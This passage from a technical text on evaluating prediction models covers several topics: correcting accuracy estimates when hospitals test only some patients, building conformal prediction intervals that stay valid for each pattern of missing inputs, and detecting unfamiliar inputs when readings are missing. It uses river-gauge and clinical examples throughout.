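The tested patients mostly have symptoms, and the model is more accurate on patients with symptoms. If its accuracy within each group is the same for tested and untested patients, it is right for 95% of the 600 patients with symptoms and 70% of the 400 without, which is 850 of the 1,000 patients, or 85%. The 90% measured on the tested patients alone was too high an estimate for all patients.

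*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same result and also works with many inputs. It divides each recorded loss by the probability that the outcome would be recorded:

estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ D_i × loss_i / π(x_i).

Here D_i is 1 if case i has a recorded outcome and 0 if not, and π(x) is the probability of a recorded outcome for cases with inputs x. Replacing the loss with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one gives an estimate of accuracy. Each tested patient without symptoms has a weight of 400/140 = 2.86, because they also represent untested patients without symptoms. CSE applies the same method to moments in time.

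*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this works. Among patients with the same inputs, who gets tested must not depend on the outcome. This is the MAR condition applied to outcomes, and the recorded data cannot confirm it. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested. Evaluators can partly check this in the data, for example by looking for groups in which no patient was tested. When the chance is small, the weights become unstable, as they do for CSE, because a tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested would represent 100 patients.

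The estimate also depends on π, which the tester usually has to estimate. A *doubly robust* estimator adds a second model, μ(x), which predicts the loss from the inputs:

estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ [μ(x_i) + D_i × (loss_i − μ(x_i)) / π(x_i)].

The result is correct if either π or μ is correct. In the example, suppose μ wrongly gives an accuracy of 90% in both groups, so the starting figure is 900 correct predictions. Among tested patients with symptoms, the model made 28 more correct predictions than μ implies, which adds 28/0.933 = 30. Among tested patients without symptoms, it made 28 fewer, which subtracts 28/0.35 = 80. The total is again 850. If μ is correct instead, the starting figure is 850 and the corrections cancel out in each group, even if π is wrong.

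A new hospital may also have a different mix of patients. Ulichney and Coston extend the estimator to this case by giving more weight to the types of patients who are more common there. If only 30% of patients at the new hospital have symptoms, the model's expected accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%. This estimate also assumes that only the mix of patients differs (covariate shift), which the recorded data cannot confirm either.

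If the tester doubts that the model is as accurate for untested patients as for tested patients in the same group, they can use a weaker assumption to get a range for the overall accuracy. Suppose the model's accuracy for untested patients is within 20 points of its accuracy for tested patients in the same group. The model is then right for between 75% and 100% of the 40 untested patients with symptoms, and between 50% and 90% of the 260 without, so its overall accuracy is between 79.0% and 90.4%. The 20-point limit is a medical judgement that the recorded data cannot confirm.

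### Two studies of selective testing in hospitals

Ulichney and Coston tried their estimator on records from American intensive-care units. They first used real patients with artificial outcomes, so that they knew the true error. The outcome was recorded for about 30% of patients, and less often for the oldest, who had the highest risk. At three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's, the new estimator had less bias than methods that corrected only for selective testing or only for the different patients. In a separate simulation, a variable missing from the data affected both testing and the outcome. All the estimators became biased, and the bias grew with the variable's influence.

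A later experiment used real laboratory results, including BNP, a marker of heart strain. For a model that predicted high BNP, the new estimator gave a clearly higher error at two of the three hospitals than the error calculated from labelled patients at the original hospital. This shows that the correction can matter, but not that the corrected figure is right, because nobody knows what the tests that doctors did not order would have shown.

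Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, used a different outcome to check predictions for untested patients. Their models use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm which arteries need treatment only by cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Using emergency patients who had this test, they trained three models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. They then applied the models to patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and compared the scores with whether those patients died or had major heart complications within 30 days.

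| | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 2,437 | 65,854 |
| Outcome used for checking | Stent or bypass surgery | Major heart complication or death |
| AUC of the three models | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |

For untested patients the AUCs are below 0.5, so patients with high scores tended to have fewer complications than those with low scores. The AUCs in the two columns are for different outcomes, so the difference between them does not reflect lost accuracy alone. The choice of outcome could explain part of the reversal, for example if doctors avoid surgery in frail patients who are more likely to die within 30 days.

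Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for the test. A patient with an abnormal ECG is likely to be tested anyway, but a patient with a normal ECG is usually tested only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. The model does not receive this other information. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of danger.

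The testing rule from their simulation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one form of the disease never shows on the ECG and affects 10% of patients, whatever their ECG looks like. Among the other patients, a second form affects 5% of those with the most normal ECGs and 35% of those with the most abnormal ones. Other warning signs are present in 90% of patients with the hidden form and 10% of the rest. Doctors test 90% of patients who have these signs. Among patients without them, doctors test 5% of those with the most normal ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal. The risk of having either form is then as follows.

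| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 14.5% | 41.5% |
| Tested patients | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| Untested patients | 7.2% | 41.5% |

A model that perfectly learns the risks of tested patients will score the most normal ECGs slightly higher than the most abnormal ones. This ranking is badly wrong for untested patients. In the simulation, weighting based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal, because testing also depended on the warning signs. Weighting by the true probability of testing given both the ECG and the warning signs restored a useful ranking. A tester should therefore estimate this probability, π, from everything the doctors knew, including information that the model doesn't receive.

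A comparison between models trained on different outcomes supports this explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had the invasive test, and applied them to the same untested American patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for complications. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. The complication rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 5.7% in the highest. All these models were checked on the same patients and outcome, so neither can explain the difference. A builder who can't add the missing information to the inputs may therefore do better to predict a narrower outcome that the inputs can show.

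### Narrowing the range without assuming that testing is random

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the random assignment of cases to decision-makers to gain information about untested cases. Suppose the 1,000 patients are assigned at random to two doctors. One tests 450 of her 500 patients, and the model is right for 390 of them. The other tests 250 of his 500, and the model is right for 240 of those.

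The model's accuracy is between 390/500 = 78% and 440/500 = 88% on the first doctor's patients, and between 48% and 98% on the second doctor's. Because the assignment was random, both ranges describe the same population, apart from sampling error, so the accuracy must lie between 78% and 88%. This range is a third as wide as the original, and it needs no assumption about why either doctor orders the test. The tester can partly check that the assignment was random by looking at how the rota works and comparing the two doctors' patients on their recorded characteristics. The method fails if senior doctors get the most difficult cases.

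A hospital can also introduce randomness on purpose. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Once such a model is in use, its advice determines which results are recorded. The paper proposes randomizing some of the model's alerts and weighting the recorded results by the known probabilities. In simulations, this corrected the performance estimates even when unrecorded factors also influenced testing.

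For the 1,000 patients, the hospital could test a random 60 of the 300 whose doctors did not order the test. If the model is right for 45 of them, or 75%, the estimate for all 300 is 225 correct predictions. The overall accuracy is then (630 + 225)/1,000 = 85.5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which narrows the range from 30 points to about 6. Random testing may be unethical when the test is invasive or risky, as catheterisation is. The hospital can instead follow the untested patients and record later complications, as in the ECG study, though complications are only a substitute for the diagnosis.

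## Prediction intervals that stay valid when inputs are missing

The scores described so far summarise a model's errors over many cases. Someone deciding whether to close a riverside road tonight needs a range for a single forecast. A *prediction interval* gives such a range, and its *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the true outcome. When inputs can be missing, intervals may have the right coverage on average and still often miss the true outcome in the hours when the gauge is not reporting.

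### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts intervals around the forecasts of any model, including a neural network, without assuming that the errors are normal. For a target coverage of 1 − α, for example 90% with α = 0.1, it takes four steps:

1. Fit the imputer and the network on the training set.
2. Compute a *score* for every case in the *calibration set*, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|.
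3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report the forecast plus or minus that score.

With 19 calibration cases, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.7 and the new forecast is 4.2, the interval runs from 2.5 to 5.9.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. If the 19 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 18 with a probability of at least 18/20 = 90%. Step 3 uses n + 1 because the new case has a rank too. Using n with ten calibration cases would select the ninth smallest error, which would cover only 9 new cases in 11, or 82%. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a poor one produces longer intervals.

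With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so a 90% guarantee requires an infinitely long interval. Small calibration sets also make coverage more variable. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, and the true coverage for one particular set typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 9 points with nine.

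Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails among consecutive hours of a flood, and between calibration data from before a change in the river and cases from after it. The river calculations below assume that the hours are far enough apart to count as independent.

### How 90% on average can mean 70% for one mask

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that imputing missing inputs keeps the cases exchangeable, as long as the imputer treats calibration cases and new cases alike. Coverage averaged over all cases is therefore still guaranteed to be at least 90%, however inaccurate the imputed values are and whether the inputs are MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

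But the coverage for a particular mask can be much lower. Suppose the river gauge is missing at random in 20% of hours, rainfall is always available, and the forecaster makes the best forecast for each mask. With a large calibration set, the method gives a half-width of 1.96. When the gauge works, the error has a standard deviation of 1, so the interval contains the true value in 95% of those hours. Without the gauge, the standard deviation is 1.89 and coverage falls to 70%. The average is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the level the method guarantees.

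*Mask-conditional coverage* means that coverage reaches the target separately for each mask. The shortest interval that achieves this for the river has length 2 × 1.645 × √(error variance). Zaffran and colleagues' general formula for outcomes that are linear in normally distributed inputs gives the same lengths.

| Mask (rainfall, gauge) | Ideal length of a 90% interval | Coverage of a fixed half-width of 1.96 |
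|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.29 | 95% |
| (1, 0) | 4.21 | 87% |
| (0, 1) | 6.21 | 70% |
| (1, 1) | 9.53 | 50% |

Correct intervals need not be longer on average. The ideal interval has length 3.29 when the gauge reading is available and 6.21 when it is missing. If the reading is missing 20% of the time, the average length is 0.8 × 3.29 + 0.2 × 6.21 = 3.87, compared with 3.92 for the fixed interval.

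A network can also learn the width of the interval. In *conformalised quantile regression* (CQR), it predicts a lower and an upper limit, here the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome. For the upper limit, the training loss adds 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. For the lower limit, it swaps these weights. The score is how far the outcome lies outside the two limits, or minus the distance to the nearer limit if it lies inside. The conformal step then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount.

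The mask matters more for prediction intervals than for an ordinary forecast. When a missing gauge reading is filled with 0.6·X1, a linear forecaster can make the best forecast without seeing the mask. But Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that linear quantile models trained on such data have the same average interval length for every mask, because nothing in the filled record shows that the gauge was down.

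Supplying the mask is not enough to keep intervals valid when training data are limited. In simulations, Zaffran and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 500 cases, giving it ten inputs and their mask. Its intervals hardly widened as more inputs went missing, so coverage fell. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network would learn the right interval limits for every mask, whatever the missingness mechanism.

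### Calibrating for the mask of the new case

The most direct fix is to calibrate separately for each mask. The interval for a forecast made without the gauge then uses only errors from other hours without the gauge. Those hours are exchangeable with the new one under any missingness mechanism, so the coverage guarantee holds for each mask.

As with separate submodels, the obstacle is the number of masks. Ten inputs have 1,023 incomplete masks, and each needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% interval. If each input is missing independently 20% of the time, a mask with five particular inputs missing and the other five present occurs about once in 9,500 cases. The builder would need about 86,000 calibration cases to expect nine with that mask.

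The 2023 study therefore uses cases with fewer gaps to calibrate intervals for cases with more. *Exact masking* keeps only the calibration cases that have every input the new case has. It then hides any other inputs the new case lacks, so that all the masks match. When a river forecast lacks the gauge reading, the program hides that reading in every complete hour, fills it in with the usual imputer, and computes the error. It drops hours without a rainfall reading, since the new hour has one. With random gaps, the errors have a variance of 3.56, which gives the ideal interval length of 6.21.

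This works if the gaps are MCAR, because a complete hour with its gauge reading hidden then has the same distribution as a real outage. If the gauge instead fails whenever its reading would exceed 2, the two distributions differ. For the forecast 2.2·X1, exact masking still gives an interval of length 6.21, but it contains the true level in only about 52% of real outages.

Exact masking can also leave too few calibration cases. With 250 calibration cases and ten inputs, each missing 20% of the time, about 27 cases are complete and can calibrate a complete new case. If each input is missing 40% of the time, the expected number falls to 1.5. In simulations at that rate, Zaffran and colleagues found that exact masking returned infinite intervals more than half the time.

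*Nested masking* keeps every calibration case and hides the inputs that the new case lacks, but a calibration case may also have gaps of its own. In the river example, the new hour has no gauge reading, so a calibration hour that already lacks rainfall is left with neither input. To make the comparison fair, the program temporarily hides the new hour's rainfall too, then uses that calibration hour's error to set a lower and an upper limit around the resulting forecast. It does this for every calibration case, and the final interval runs from about the 10th percentile of the lower limits to the 90th percentile of the upper ones.

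Because some of these limits come from cases with less information, the intervals tend to be too wide. The 2023 proof assumes MCAR and that extra gaps always spread the outcome's distribution outwards, and it covers only a modified version of the method. The 2024 study drops the assumption about spread but guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α for each mask, which is 80% when the builder asks for 90%. In practice, nested masking usually covers more than 90%.

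The method in the 2024 study also allows intermediate choices. One is to keep only the calibration cases that lack at most two of the inputs present in the new case. This made the intervals 5.5% shorter than those from nested masking when 20% of the data were missing, and nearly 9.5% shorter when 40% were missing.

### Why rare masks force wide intervals

A builder might hope for a method that guarantees 90% for every mask without assumptions about the gaps. Zaffran and colleagues proved that any such method must usually give useless intervals for rare masks. If a mask has probability p and the method has n independent cases to learn from, then

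P(interval is infinitely long) ≥ 1 − α − p × √(n + 1).

For a mask that occurs once in 10,000 cases, with 10,000 cases available, the bound is about 0.9 − 0.0001 × 100 = 0.89, so at least 89% of the intervals for that mask would have infinite length. For a mask that occurs in 1% of cases, with 500 cases available, the bound is still about 68%.

The proof compares two scenarios that differ only in how widely outcomes vary under the rare mask. The spread is ordinary in the first scenario and enormous in the second. A sample will usually contain too few cases with the mask to show which scenario it came from. The method must achieve 90% coverage in both, so it has to give an enormous interval in the second scenario and therefore the same interval in the first, where a much narrower one would be enough. The limit is 1 − α rather than 1 because a method could achieve 90% coverage without using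 the data, by returning an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time.

The problem remains under weak assumptions, including a MAR condition on the inputs alone. If the builder assumes only that the mask is independent of the inputs, the outcome could still depend directly on the mask. If the builder assumes only that the mask has no effect on the outcome once all the inputs are known, the missing inputs could still have unusual values. The MCAR condition behind exact masking rules out both possibilities, so evidence from common masks can be used for rare ones.

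Exact and nested masking kept their coverage for each mask in simulations with five MAR and eleven MNAR mechanisms, even though these fall outside the conditions of their proof. They lost this coverage when the outcome depended directly on the mask, unless the imputation was accurate enough. The data were artificial, and the failing river gauge shows that a more extreme MNAR mechanism can seriously reduce coverage.

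### Reweighting after multiple imputation

In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) try to correct for gaps that are not random. Their method first fills each gap in the calibration set with a random draw, as in multiple imputation. The draws can use the outcome because the network is not trained on the filled values. The method then hides the inputs that the new case lacks, so every calibration case has the same mask as the new case and none is discarded.

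These cases may still differ from real cases with that mask, so each one receives a weight:

weight = density among real cases with the mask / density among the filled and masked cases.

Both are joint densities of the visible inputs and the outcome. For the gauge that fails above 2, an hour with a rainfall of 1 and a level of 6 is about 21 times as common among outages as among all hours, so its weight is about 21. An hour with the same rainfall and a level of 2.2 has a weight of about 0.02. With these weights, the half-width around 2.2·X1 grows from 3.10 to about 4.9, and coverage in real outages returns to 90%.

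One version of the method takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The other, called ARC, keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight and then applies ordinary split conformal prediction. Fan and colleagues proved that both versions reach the target coverage for every mask under any missingness mechanism if the weights are exactly right and the imputer can produce every value that really occurs. ARC also needs an upper limit on the weights.

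This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the exact weights contain the information that is lacking when masks are rare. In practice, the program trains a classifier to tell real cases from filled ones and converts its probabilities into weights. Wrong weights can lower coverage by up to the total variation distance between the true distribution and the one the weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

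The simulations show this kind of loss. With 100 inputs, the weighted version covered about 88% of cases, while ARC covered 91% and nested masking 93%. These figures are averages over groups of 100 masks, so coverage for individual masks could be worse. In a simulation with ten inputs, ordinary split conformal prediction on imputed data covered 90.6% of cases on average but 61.8% for the worst mask. Most of the improvement over this baseline came from matching the masks, since leaving out the weights reduced coverage for the worst mask only to about 89%.

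### Distances, local widths and trees

*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (Kong, Liu and Yang, 2025) extends exact masking with information about which calibration cases resemble the new one. Its distance-weighted method gives full weight to cases that originally had the same mask as the new case. It ranks the others by their distance from the new case and multiplies the weight by a factor such as 0.99 for each step down the ranking. Its localised method estimates how large the errors tend to be near each case and calibrates the difference between the actual error and this estimate, so an hour in a region of large errors gets a wider interval.

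Kong and colleagues describe their assumption about missing values as milder than the one behind exact masking, but their coverage theorems also require values to be missing completely at random (MCAR). A further weakness is that the proof for the distance-weighted method treats the weights as fixed in advance, although they depend on distances to the new case.

Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, avoid imputation in the calibration step. They use a set of decision trees that accept blanks, and describe each case by the trees' outputs and its mask. A linear function of this description sets the largest score that the interval allows. The program fits the function to the calibration scores with a quantile loss and a penalty on large coefficients. What the method guarantees depends on which coefficients escape the penalty:

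- If the program leaves the coefficients for the separate mask entries unpenalised, coverage is at least 90% among all cases in which a given input is missing.
- If it adds an unpenalised term for each mask in the calibration set, coverage is at least 90% for each of those masks.
- For any other mask, the guarantee is approximate, with an error that depends partly on how well the trees and mask entries can single out that mask.

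None of these guarantees requires the gaps to be random, but the guarantee for a single input is weaker than one for a mask. Half the river hours without rainfall data also lack a gauge reading, so the method could reach 90% coverage for hours without rainfall data by covering 98% of those with a gauge reading and 82% of those without. The guarantee for each calibration mask is stronger, but a mask with fewer than nine calibration cases still gets an infinite interval, as it would with separate calibration.

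### Coverage and length on real data

Kong and colleagues provide the clearest comparison on data with real gaps. They predicted the logarithm of foreign investment in Chinese provinces from three inputs. Their data included 90 complete records, 59 records missing the figure for foreign capital used and 221 missing court income. Each cell gives the coverage and average length of intervals that should cover 90%.

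| Method | Complete | Foreign capital missing | Court income missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 94.9%, 3.58 | 75.6%, 3.56 | 92.2%, 3.58 |
| CQR | 91.7%, 3.59 | 76.6%, 3.87 | 93.0%, 3.85 |
| Exact masking | 90.5%, 3.59 | 91.5%, 5.53 | 90.6%, 3.55 |
| Nested masking | 97.4%, 5.02 | 99.9%, 8.69 | 97.9%, 6.03 |
| Distance-weighted | 91.6%, 3.29 | 91.4%, 5.90 | 90.2%, 3.31 |
| Localised | 90.1%, 3.03 | 89.9%, 5.49 | 89.3%, 3.16 |

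Ordinary split conformal prediction and CQR both reached 90% coverage on average, but they missed almost a quarter of the outcomes when foreign capital was missing. Exact masking and both new methods came close to 90% coverage for all three masks. They lengthened the intervals a lot when foreign capital was missing and hardly at all when court income was missing, so the interval lengths also show which input the forecast depends on most.

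The 372 original records match 31 provinces over twelve years, so random splits probably put the same province in both the calibration and test data. The results are therefore weak evidence that the intervals would stay valid for a new province. Valid intervals can also be too long to use. If the logarithm is natural, a length of 5.49 means the upper limit is over 240 times the lower on the original scale.

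A second dataset, on concrete strength, has eight inputs and 1,030 samples. Kong and colleagues deleted 20% of the values at random. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 95.2% of complete cases but only 79.0% of cases with four inputs missing. The localised method covered 90.2% of complete cases, with an interval length of 35.4, and 90.0% of cases with four inputs missing, with a length of 52.9. Exact masking also stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were longer, at 42.6 and 53.4.

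The new methods may account for little of the reduction in interval length. Kong and colleagues used a network trained on squared error for their own methods and a quantile network for exact and nested masking. On the concrete data, the squared-error network's intervals were 10% shorter than the quantile network's before any correction for masks (39.6 against 44.0). The localised method's intervals were also 10% shorter on average than those from exact masking (40.9 against 45.5). A fair comparison would use the same network for all the methods.

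Fan and colleagues tested their reweighting on the same concrete data with half the values deleted at random. Exact masking, nested masking and both reweighted versions reached 90% coverage for all 255 masks. The weighted intervals were 10% shorter than those of nested masking, and ARC's were 12% shorter. When 20% of the values in four inputs were missing, and which ones were missing depended on the other four inputs, coverage for the worst mask ranged from 89.1% to 90.8% across the methods. The margins of error were about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences in coverage are too small to tell the methods apart. ARC's intervals were 7.5% shorter than those of nested masking in this case.

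In the largest test on real data in these studies, Zaffran and colleagues used hospital records to predict the level of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, for 28,855 severely injured patients. The records had seven inputs, with 7% of values missing on average. Average coverage was above 90% for all the conformal methods, but CQR's coverage fell below 90% for patients with complete records, while that of both masking methods stayed above it. The researchers left out seven masks with 200 patients or fewer, so they did not test the rare masks for which coverage is hardest to achieve.

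For the river, the builder can combine these methods according to the cause of each gap. At the deployment rates in the inventory, 500 calibration hours would include about 245 complete hours, 245 that lack only the gauge reading, 5 that lack only rainfall and 5 that lack both. The first two groups are large enough to calibrate separately, which requires no assumption about why the gauge fails. For hours that lack only rainfall readings, the builder can calibrate on the 245 complete hours with rainfall hidden. For hours that lack both, the builder should hide rainfall in the 245 real gauge outages rather than hide both readings in complete hours. The intervals are then valid as long as the rainfall logger restarts at random, even if floods cause the gauge outages.

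## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Prediction intervals lose their guarantee when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, and the forecast itself gives no sign that this has happened. Builders therefore often add an *OOD detector*, a program that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. It works in three steps:

1. Compute a score S(x) for the new input, with higher scores for less familiar inputs.
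2. Compare the score with a threshold λ.
3. Raise an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ.

Builders usually have only familiar cases, so they often set the threshold λ at a value where 95% or 99% of held-out familiar cases raise no alarm.

For the river, a suitable score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input lies from the average, given how the inputs normally vary together. For two standardised inputs with correlation 0.6, it is

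S(x) = (x1² − 1.2·x1·x2 + x2²) / 0.64.

With rainfall at 2 and the gauge at −2, the score is 12.8/0.64 = 20. Each reading is only two standard deviations from its mean, but heavy rain with a low river is an unusual combination. The detector raises an alarm because the score is above 9.21, a level that only 1% of familiar hours exceed. Scores of 20 or more occur in about one familiar hour in 22,000, or once every two and a half years.

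### How to judge a detector

The AUROC is the AUC applied to this task. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value below 0.5 means unfamiliar cases tend to look more familiar than the ones that really are familiar.

Researchers also report errors at one threshold, but they use the name FPR@95 for two quantities. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* sets the threshold to detect 95% of unfamiliar cases and reports the share of familiar cases wrongly flagged. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set it to accept 95% of familiar cases and report the share of unfamiliar cases missed. Anyone comparing papers should check which definition each uses.

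The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, as well as on its detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 10 of 10,000 hours of data are unlike the training data, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises about 500 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

### Five kinds of score

*Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) uses the output of a classifier. The network computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities:

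p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), with S(x) = 1 − max_k p_k.

The idea is that a network should be less certain about inputs unlike those it has seen.

*Energy* also uses the logits, but keeps information about their overall size:

S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The logits (5, 2, 1) and (2, −1, −2) both give a highest probability of 0.94, so their MSP scores are the same. Their energies are −5.07 and −2.07, and the second input's higher energy suggests it is less like the training data.

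Both scores can fail far from the training data. As an input moves away in any fixed direction, the logits of a ReLU network eventually change linearly, and the differences between them usually keep growing. For example, if one logit is 2x and the other is 0, the highest probability is 0.88 at x = 1 and over 0.99999999 at x = 10. The energy falls from −2.13 to −20, so the input at x = 10 looks more familiar by both scores.

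The *Mahalanobis distance* can also use the features e(x) that a classifier computes in its last hidden layer. If μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix within classes, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

*Ensembles* consist of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. For a forecaster, the score can be the variance of their forecasts. For a classifier, it can be

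S(x) = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

If two networks predict flood probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this score is 0.37. If both predict 0.5, it is 0. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the first.

*Density models* estimate the distribution of the training inputs, p(x), without using the outcome, and the score is −log p(x). For normally distributed inputs, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) fits a normal distribution that varies mainly in a few directions. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, often serves the same purpose. Its score is the reconstruction error.

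The river forecaster predicts a level instead of a class, so it has no class probabilities from which to compute MSP or energy. The other three scores are still available.

### How a gap can hide an unfamiliar input

If the gauge fails in the hour when it would have read −2, whether the detector raises an alarm depends on what it receives in place of the reading.

| Input to the detector | Squared distance | 99% limit | Alarm? |
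|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall 2, gauge −2 | 20 | 9.21 | Yes |
| Rainfall 2, gauge filled with the mean, 0 | 6.25 | 9.21 | No |
| Rainfall 2, gauge filled with the conditional mean, 1.2 | 4 | 9.21 | No |
| Rainfall 2 alone | 4 | 6.63 | No |

The more accurate imputer makes the strange combination harder to detect, because it fills in the value that normally goes with heavy rain. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* describes the same effect in neural imputers trained on normal data, which make anomalies look more normal and so reduce detection accuracy. It also describes ImAD, which trains the imputer and detector together and generates artificial anomalies to reduce this bias.

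When the gauge is out, no detector can distinguish an hour in which it would have read −2 from one in which it would have read 1.2, because both leave the same record. Replacing the missing reading with a random draw instead of the mean would raise an alarm in 2.2% of outages with a rainfall of 2, but these alarms would be equally common in ordinary and strange hours.

The missing evidence may be elsewhere in the record. If the gauge read −2 an hour before it failed, the builder can add that reading to the detector's inputs. If the correlation between current rainfall and the previous hour's gauge reading is assumed to be 0.57, the squared distance is 18.6, which is high enough to trigger the alarm again.

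A lasting change in the river can also go unnoticed. Suppose a new dam upstream of the gauge holds water back during rain. The correlation between rainfall and the gauge reading changes from 0.6 to −0.6, but each input keeps its mean and variance, and the level at the town still follows X1 + 2·X2 plus noise.

| | Gauge working | Gauge missing |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for hours after the dam | 0.60 | 0.50 |
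| Forecast error variance before the dam | 1 | 3.56 |
| Forecast error variance after the dam | 1 | 9.32 |

The detector has some power when the gauge works, but the forecasts are then as accurate as before. When the gauge is missing, the forecast 2.2·X1 is badly wrong, but rainfall has the same distribution as before, so no detector that uses only rainfall can do better than guessing.

Even with both readings, only 13.5% of the hours after the dam exceed the 99% limit, because many of them would have been ordinary before it. The average squared distance over many hours provides much stronger evidence. It rises from 2 to 4.25 after the dam, while its standard deviation over 100 independent familiar hours is only 0.2. The builder should therefore monitor this average over complete hours as well as checking each hour.

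### False alarms caused by the mask

The opposite error occurs when a familiar case raises an alarm only because of its gaps. Filling gaps with the mean can cause this error when inputs are strongly correlated. If rainfall and the gauge had a correlation of 0.9, an hour with a rainfall of 1.5 and a missing gauge reading filled with 0 would have a squared distance of 11.8. The rainfall is ordinary, but the filled value makes the combination look unusual. About 19% of ordinary outages would raise an alarm, instead of the intended 1%.

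Giving the detector the mask as an extra input can be worse. Rainfall is missing in 2% of hours, so its mask entry has mean 0.02 and variance 0.0196. If the mask is independent of the readings, a missing rainfall value adds 0.98²/0.0196 = 49 to the squared distance. The 99% limit for three inputs is 11.34, so every restart of the rainfall logger raises an alarm, although the training data contain many such restarts.

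The remedy is to compute the distance from only the recorded inputs and to set a separate limit for each mask. When only rainfall is recorded, the limit is 6.63. Filling in the missing gauge reading with its conditional mean gives the same distance as leaving the gauge out, but comparing that distance with 9.21, the limit for two inputs, would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.24% and miss more unfamiliar cases.

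Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, compared five ways to handle missing inputs in three detectors. Their recommendations depend on the detector:

- For an isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate a case from the others, they recommend sending the case down both branches whenever a split needs a missing input, with weights based on the training data.
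- For LODA, which combines histograms of random projections, they recommend filling in the most probable value.
- For an ensemble of Gaussian mixture models, they recommend using the density of the recorded inputs alone.

Filling with the mean was not the recommended choice for any of the three.

An unusual mask can still be a useful warning. If outages suddenly become twice as common, the equipment or the river has probably changed. A mask that never occurred in training is also a reason for caution. The builder should therefore monitor masks with a separate alarm, so users can tell whether the readings or the gaps are unusual.

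### Tests on hospital records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained networks on medical tables to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify unfamiliar patients. When the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen input by factors from 10 to 10,000, most networks became more certain as the values became more extreme, and their AUROCs for detecting the altered inputs fell well below 0.5. Ordinary ensembles failed too. An autoencoder and probabilistic PCA detected the altered inputs, but neither could reliably detect most patient groups left out of training, such as people with epilepsy. Newborns were the exception, and they differed from the training patients on more inputs than any other group.

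*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) extended the comparison to 24 detectors, using two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, the second of which covers many American hospitals. *Far* OOD patients came from the database not used for training, while *near* OOD patients came from the same database as the training data but belonged to a group left out of training. The table gives AUROCs, and both of its near-OOD tests use MIMIC-IV.

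| Detector | Far: trained on eICU | Far: trained on MIMIC-IV | Near: other first care unit | Near: not over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 |
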